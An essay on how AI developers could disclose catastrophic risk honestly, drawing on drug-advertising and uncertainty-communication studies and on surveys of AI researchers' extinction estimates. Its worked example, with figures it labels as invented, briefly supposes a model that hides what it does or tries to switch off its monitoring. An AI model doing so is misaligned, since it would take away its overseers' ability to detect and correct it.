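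In 2020 Michael Blastland and colleagues proposed five rules for informing people without persuading them. Kerr and colleagues summarise the rules: aim to inform, offer balance without presenting two sides as equally well supported when they aren't, disclose uncertainty, state how good the evidence is, and correct misinformation before readers see it.

Persuasion is sometimes defensible. *Health communication in and out of public health emergencies* gives the example of seat belts, where the authorities have good reason to think they know what is best. It argues for openness where there are important uncertainties or disagreements, and catastrophic AI risk involves many of both.

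### The steps, in order

A developer that wants to write honestly about a planned model could work through these steps:

1. Name the decision the reader faces.
2. Separate benefits people already have from benefits the developer forecasts.
3. Give each benefit and each risk a time span, a source and a range.
4. Use the same format for both.
5. Say who would gain and who would bear the risk.
6. Say what a delay would cost and what it would buy.
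7. Disclose what the developer itself stands to gain.
8. Name a finding that would make the developer stop.
9. Test the text on readers before publishing it, and rewrite what they misunderstand.
10. Correct errors publicly, in the same place as the original claim.

Experiments support some of these steps, mainly the ones about ranges, format and testing. The rest follow from the definition. For example, a reader who doesn't know who bears a risk has an incomplete picture of it.

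A developer could start with the decision its audience faces, because that determines which facts matter. *Risk Perception and Communication Unplugged* (Fischhoff, 1995) describes Jon Merz's study of an operation to clear an artery in the neck. Merz calculated how much each possible side effect would change a rational patient's choice, and found that only a few made any practical difference. Fischhoff concludes that doctors should hide nothing, but that their main duty is to make sure patients understand those few facts. Likewise, a voter considering a law on AI licences needs to know the chance of catastrophe more than they need a list of 40 possible harms, which might give extinction no more emphasis than spam.

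Fischhoff also gives a rough history of how organisations learn to talk about risk. They first think they only have to get the numbers right, then that they have to tell people the numbers, and then that they have to explain them. Next they compare the risk with others that people already accept, then try to show that the technology is a good deal. Finally they learn to treat people with respect and to make them partners in managing the risk. Fischhoff thinks organisations need all of these skills. He admits that nobody has documented this history systematically, so it is an experienced researcher's judgement rather than a finding.

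Frontier developers have mostly told the public that AI is a good deal without first giving a probability of catastrophe, and nobody can judge the deal without one. Comparing AI with familiar dangers such as driving would not be a substitute. As Fischhoff points out, people can sensibly accept a large risk that brings large benefits and refuse a small one that brings none. Fischhoff also cites a guide for chemical plant managers that contains repeated warnings, in capital letters, that such comparisons could severely damage the managers' credibility.

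Medicine shows why forecast benefits should be labelled as forecasts. In 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave early approval to Avastin for advanced breast cancer because the drug modestly slowed tumour growth. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* (Wang, Davis and colleagues, 2026) reports that the follow-up trial did not show that it extended women's lives, and the FDA revoked the approval in 2011. Slower tumour growth was a surrogate outcome, a measurement that stands in for the benefit patients care about. Similarly, an AI system that suggests a promising molecule has not yet produced a cure.

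Readers can learn this distinction quickly. *The Drug Facts Box* (Schwartz and Woloshin, 2013) describes a trial in which some people read a brief explanation of surrogate outcomes before choosing between two cholesterol drugs. Of those who read it, 71 per cent chose the drug that reduced heart attacks over the one that only lowered cholesterol, compared with 59 per cent of those who did not.

### Benefits and harms in the same table

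Balanced disclosure means stating benefits and harms together, in the same format and with equal prominence. Drug advertising is a precedent. American rules require a "fair balance" between a drug's effectiveness and its side effects, but the results are poor. Schwartz and Woloshin found that only 13 per cent of drug advertisements in popular magazines gave any data on benefits. A related rule requires advertisers to summarise a drug's effectiveness, but the FDA takes this to mean what the drug is for, not how well it works.

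One advertisement for Abilify, an antipsychotic that doctors can add to an antidepressant, showed a cartoon woman dragged down by a ball and chain. Readers learned nothing about how much the drug helps. The advertisement listed akathisia, a severe inability to keep still, alongside headache and nausea. In the trials, 25 per cent of patients on the drug had akathisia, compared with 4 per cent on a placebo.

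Schwartz and Woloshin designed the drug facts box, a one-page table showing what happened to people with and without the drug, to replace this sort of thing. The box for Abilify shows that 11 more patients in every 100 improved substantially with the drug than without it, and 21 more had akathisia. Given those numbers, some patients would take the drug and others would not, but either choice would be hard to make from the cartoon.

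The two columns also prevent the common trick of reporting a percentage reduction in risk without the actual risk. An advertisement for the cholesterol drug Lipitor promised to cut the risk of stroke by nearly half. The risk over four years fell from 2.8 per cent to 1.5 per cent, so the drug prevented a stroke in about one patient in 77. A developer that claims to have halved the risk from its models tells readers very little unless it also says whether the risk fell from 20 per cent to 10 per cent or from 0.2 per cent to 0.1 per cent.

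In a randomised trial by Schwartz and Woloshin with 231 people, 68 per cent of those who saw advertisements with facts boxes chose the better of two heartburn drugs, compared with 31 per cent of those who saw the standard advertisements. The boxes contained information that the standard advertisements left out, so the trial doesn't show that a table works better than a paragraph with the same facts. Schwartz and Woloshin disclosed that they had founded a company, Informulary, and owned shares in it. A frontier developer should likewise disclose its own stake.

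Brick, McDowell and Freeman (2020), in *Risk communication in tables versus text*, tested the effect of format alone. They gave 2,305 people in the UK the same facts about antibiotics for ear infections or flu vaccines, either in a table or in prose. The typical table reader understood the facts better than about 65 per cent of the prose readers. Six weeks later, the table readers remembered barely more than the prose readers. The two groups trusted the information equally and made similar choices about treatment, so the table improved understanding without steering people towards a decision.

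Before this trial, there was little evidence on fact boxes. *Efficacy of Three Numerical Presentation Formats on Lay People's Comprehension* reports that only two small randomised trials of them were eligible for a guideline on health information, which made no clear recommendation.

AI leaders put dates on the benefits they promise but are vague about the chance of catastrophe. Drug advertisements do the opposite, listing the harms but describing the benefit vaguely. A table of benefits and harms would make either omission obvious because it would have an empty cell.

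But balanced disclosure can also mislead. Wang and colleagues describe mock advertisements that prominently displayed figures on a drug's severe harms. People who saw them judged the drug riskier, as they should, but also less effective. In the experiments on nuclear power, people who learned of a risk also judged the benefit to be lower. An honest table could likewise mislead readers if it made them think AI is less likely to help cure cancer than the evidence suggests. A developer therefore has to test what readers believe about both the risks and the benefits.

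### Giving a range without losing trust

Companies may fear that admitting uncertainty will make people distrust them. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people (*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, 2020). In the first, some participants read that the UK had an estimated 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others read the same figure with a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or with a statement that there was some uncertainty and the number could be somewhat higher or lower.

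Across the four experiments, the range reduced trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and the verbal statement reduced it by 0.55. The range had almost no effect on trust in the people who produced the number, while the verbal statement lowered it by 0.21. In a further test with 1,531 readers of a *BBC News* article, a range did not significantly reduce trust in the number or the people who produced it. Calling a figure "estimated" didn't reduce trust either, but mostly because readers didn't notice that the word meant anything.

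A later survey experiment with 10,519 people supports this. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) found that giving a range around COVID-19 statistics may slightly lower trust in the number but does not affect trust in its source. But in older studies reviewed in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, 8 to 20 per cent of participants took a range as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence, while 25 to 49 per cent took it as a sign of honesty and competence.

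These results are encouraging for a developer that wants to give a range, but the experiments concerned facts about the present, such as how many people had jobs. An estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe is a forecast, and its range is far wider. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the range, participants' sense of how uncertain the number was did not change significantly. Someone who reads "between 0.01 and 15 per cent" may therefore notice that the figure is uncertain without noticing that the top of the range is 1,500 times the bottom, so the developer should also say this in words.

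### Reporting a probability that experts dispute

The best-known estimate of catastrophic AI risk comes from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, described in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026). In the survey, 1,321 researchers estimated how likely future advances in AI were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 per cent. The mean was higher, at 16.2 per cent, because some researchers gave very high figures.

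A company could quote the 5 per cent to reassure people, and a campaigner could quote the 16 per cent to alarm them. The wording of the question also matters. Other researchers in the same survey answered a question about catastrophe caused by humans failing to control advanced AI, and their median was 10 per cent. Losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe, so it can't be more likely than all of them together, and the answers are evidently not precise calculations.

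Superforecasters, who have a good record of forecasting on other subjects, give lower figures. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, their median estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38 per cent, while AI specialists' median was 3 per cent. Months of debate did little to narrow the gap. The tournament question covered only extinction and had a deadline, whereas the researchers' question included disempowerment and had none, so the figures are not directly comparable. They also predate the AI systems of 2026, so a developer should include newer answers to the same questions where it can find them.

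Who answers a survey can affect the results even more than the wording does. Kestin and Soares surveyed 89 people at a March 2026 Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The median estimate of the risk was between 40 and 60 per cent beforehand, and between 60 and 80 per cent after about an hour of talk and discussion. Those who had known little about the subject raised their estimates by an average of 12 percentage points. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. The audience had chosen to come, Soares was the speaker and had co-written the book, and respondents were told to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. The results are therefore useful evidence of how easily newcomers' estimates move, but very weak evidence about the risk itself.

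Some researchers object to asking for probabilities at all. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) argue that the 2023 survey treated researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future and hid how much their views differ. In the summer of 2024, they instead asked researchers to write down the one thing about AI that worried them most. Only 3 per cent named existential risk, while 11 per cent named malicious use and 7 per cent named jobs. Of their survey's 4,260 respondents, 87 per cent thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

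These answers are consistent with the 2023 survey, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent and still worry most about fraud, which is already happening. But a developer could easily mislead people by quoting the 3 per cent alone, especially if readers mistook the share of researchers who named extinction for its probability. Both surveys also depend on who chose to reply. O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 researchers and analysed answers from about 4 per cent of them.

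The criticism is a good reason not to publish a median by itself. A developer could write this instead:

> In a 2023 survey, at least half of 1,321 AI researchers put the chance that AI causes human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of human power, at 5 per cent or less. The average was 16 per cent, because some gave much higher figures. Skilled forecasters, asked in 2022 about extinction by 2100, typically said less than 1 per cent. Nobody has a record of correctly forecasting events like this.

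### A promotional paragraph, rewritten

Suppose a developer plans to train a model called M5 and publishes this invented paragraph:

> M5 will transform medicine. AI is already saving lives in hospitals, and our scientists believe M5 could help end cancer within a decade. Like every powerful technology, AI carries risks, and we take safety extremely seriously. But every day of delay leads to more deaths.

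All the figures in the rewritten version are invented, although the estimate of the harm from a delay uses the real number of cancer deaths, about 10 million a year.

> We want to start training M5 in March. Parliament is deciding whether companies like ours should need a licence first, and you can send it your views until 1 February. Our current model helps doctors in 40 hospitals read breast scans. In a trial, it found one extra cancer for every 1,000 women screened. Those hospitals can keep using it whether or not we build M5. M5 might help find new cancer drugs. It might also cause a catastrophe. We asked 30 outside cancer researchers about the drugs and 30 outside AI researchers about the catastrophe. The table shows each group's middle answer, with the lowest and highest in brackets. These are forecasts, and the AI researchers disagree enormously.

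| Chances out of 100, by 2040 | If we start in March | If we wait two years |
|---|---|---|
| M5 leads to drugs that cut cancer deaths by a tenth | 20 (2 to 60) | 17 (2 to 55) |
| M5 kills most people or permanently ends human control | 1 (0.01 to 15) | 0.6 (0.01 to 12) |

> If the drugs work, waiting two years would mean about 2 million more deaths from cancer. We would use those two years to learn how to detect a model that hides what it is doing. Patients in rich countries would probably get the drugs first, but a catastrophe would threaten everyone, including people who never use AI. We expect M5 to earn us $5 billion a year, and most of our staff own shares in the company. An outside laboratory will test M5 every month during training. If it finds that M5 has tried to switch off its monitoring, we will stop training, publish the result within a week, and not restart until the laboratory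 agrees.

The new opening states what readers can influence and by when. In the original, "already saving lives" came just before the claim about ending cancer, so a real but modest benefit made a much larger forecast seem more credible. The rewrite puts the two in separate paragraphs and states that the existing benefit doesn't depend on M5.

The revised statement cites a panel of outsiders instead of saying "our scientists believe", and it replaces "end cancer" with an outcome that someone could check in 2040. It drops the phrase about taking safety seriously, which no reader could test. Instead, it gives a probability of catastrophe, in the same units and with the same deadline as the benefit, and names a finding that would stop the project. The sentence about who gains reflects a concern that AI researchers share. A large majority of those O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed worried that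 some people would benefit more than others and that some would suffer more.

On these figures, the original claim that waiting would lead to more deaths is true, but it leaves out the lives that waiting could save. A two-year delay would lead to 2 million deaths if the drugs work, and the chance of that is 20 per cent, so the expected toll is 400,000 deaths. The delay would also lower the chance of catastrophe by 0.4 percentage points. If the catastrophe killed all 8 billion people, that reduction would save an expected 32 million lives. The expected deaths and lives saved would be equal if the delay lowered the chance of catastrophe by only 0.005 percentage points. The panel's estimates range so widely that some members might well think the true reduction is smaller than that, and they could reasonably oppose the delay.

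Before publishing, the company should give the text to people who have not seen it, then ask them whether any hospital uses M5, how likely the panel thought a catastrophe was, and whether its members agreed. If 60 of 200 readers think that hospitals already use M5, the second paragraph needs more work. The company should not ask which draft makes readers most enthusiastic about M5, because the purpose is to check whether they understand the text. Fischhoff also recommends finding out what people already believe before drafting anything, partly through open-ended questions, so that the text can fill gaps in their knowledge.

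If a later trial finds only half the benefit first reported for the scan-reading model, the developer should put the correction at the top of the same page. People are likely to accept the correction more readily if the first version was open about its uncertainty. *Health communication in and out of public health emergencies* suggests this, and the experiments with vaccine announcements found the same.

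The rewritten text is several times as long as the original. The balanced vaccine text that Kerr and colleagues tested was also longer than the persuasive one (542 words versus 289), and readers found it took slightly more effort to read. A television advertisement could not include all of the rewritten text, but it could show the two rows of the table for as long as it shows the grateful patients.

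### Objections

A company that follows these steps may lose support to a rival that doesn't, and the evidence supports this objection. In the experiment on a new nuclear power station, readers trusted the balanced text more, but the persuasive text won more support. People who saw figures on severe harms in the mock drug advertisements were less likely to consider using the drug. Fischhoff warns that the first communicators to "come clean" may get a mixed reception, because an audience used to confident experts can mistake candour for evasion.

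However, people who doubted vaccines or nuclear power trusted the balanced text more than the persuasive one, and they argued with it less in their heads. Kerr and colleagues tested the five rules together, so nobody knows which of them helped. A developer whose main problem is a distrustful public might gain from following them, but it would be unwise to count on it.

Rules that applied to every developer would remove most of the disadvantage. A law could require any developer that publicly predicts a benefit from a future model to show an estimate of catastrophic risk beside it, at the same size. American courts are more willing to uphold required disclosures that are factual and uncontroversial, and the chance of an AI catastrophe is controversial. Requiring a company to report what a named panel answered would be legally safer, because the panel's answer is a matter of fact. Someone would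 also have to enforce the rule. Wang and colleagues cite a study of drug companies' sales visits to doctors in the United States, Canada and France, in which the sales representatives rarely mentioned serious harms, even where regulations required fair balance.

Another objection is that numbers make guesses look like science. A table about M5 does look much like the one about Abilify, so the rewritten text calls its figures forecasts and prints the lowest and highest answers. Leaving the numbers out would not improve the guesses. If a chief executive calls the risk "very small", one reader may think of 1 in 100 and another of 1 in a million, and they will not know that they disagree. A developer can address this objection without outside help by labelling its figures carefully.

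Warnings might also make people give up. Ron Theusch, the truck driver, said there was nothing he could do to control AI. His remark shows that some people are fatalistic, but not that honest warnings make them so. In 2000, Kim Witte and Mike Allen combined the results of many experiments on frightening health messages and found that strong warnings changed behaviour most when people also learned of something effective they could do. Without that, people were more likely to respond defensively. This is another reason to begin with a decision that readers can influence. At the Harvard event, agreement that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority rose from 93 to 96 per cent after the talk. The warning did not seem to make that audience give up, but people who go to such events are probably less fatalistic than most.

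Publishing some details about a model's risks could help people do harm. A developer that finds its model can help make a biological weapon should publish how serious the problem is and what it has done about it, but not the steps the model gave. It can also say that it has left details out. But a company could use security as an excuse to hide an embarrassing result, and the public would have no way to tell. An independent body with access to the full results could check whether each omission is justified.

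An independent body is also the best answer to the objection that a company can't judge itself. Even an honest company has to decide what counts as a catastrophe, whom to put on the panel and which tests to run, and each choice can change the figures. Drug labels, which companies write and the FDA reviews, show how much a company's own summary can leave out. The FDA's medical and statistical reviewers recommended against approving a stronger dose of Aricept, a dementia drug, but Schwartz and Woloshin found no mention of this on its label. Wang and colleagues cite research showing that labels for new cancer drugs included fewer than half the uncertainties that FDA reviewers had thought important.

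If that can happen with a regulator checking every label, a developer's unchecked summary of its own risks deserves even less confidence. Someone outside the company should choose the panel and write the table, with funding the company can't withdraw. Schwartz and Woloshin hoped the FDA's reviewers would do this for drugs, since the reviewers had already seen all the trial data. In 2007, seven reviewers drafted facts boxes as a pilot. Evaluators who test frontier models before release would be in a similar position.
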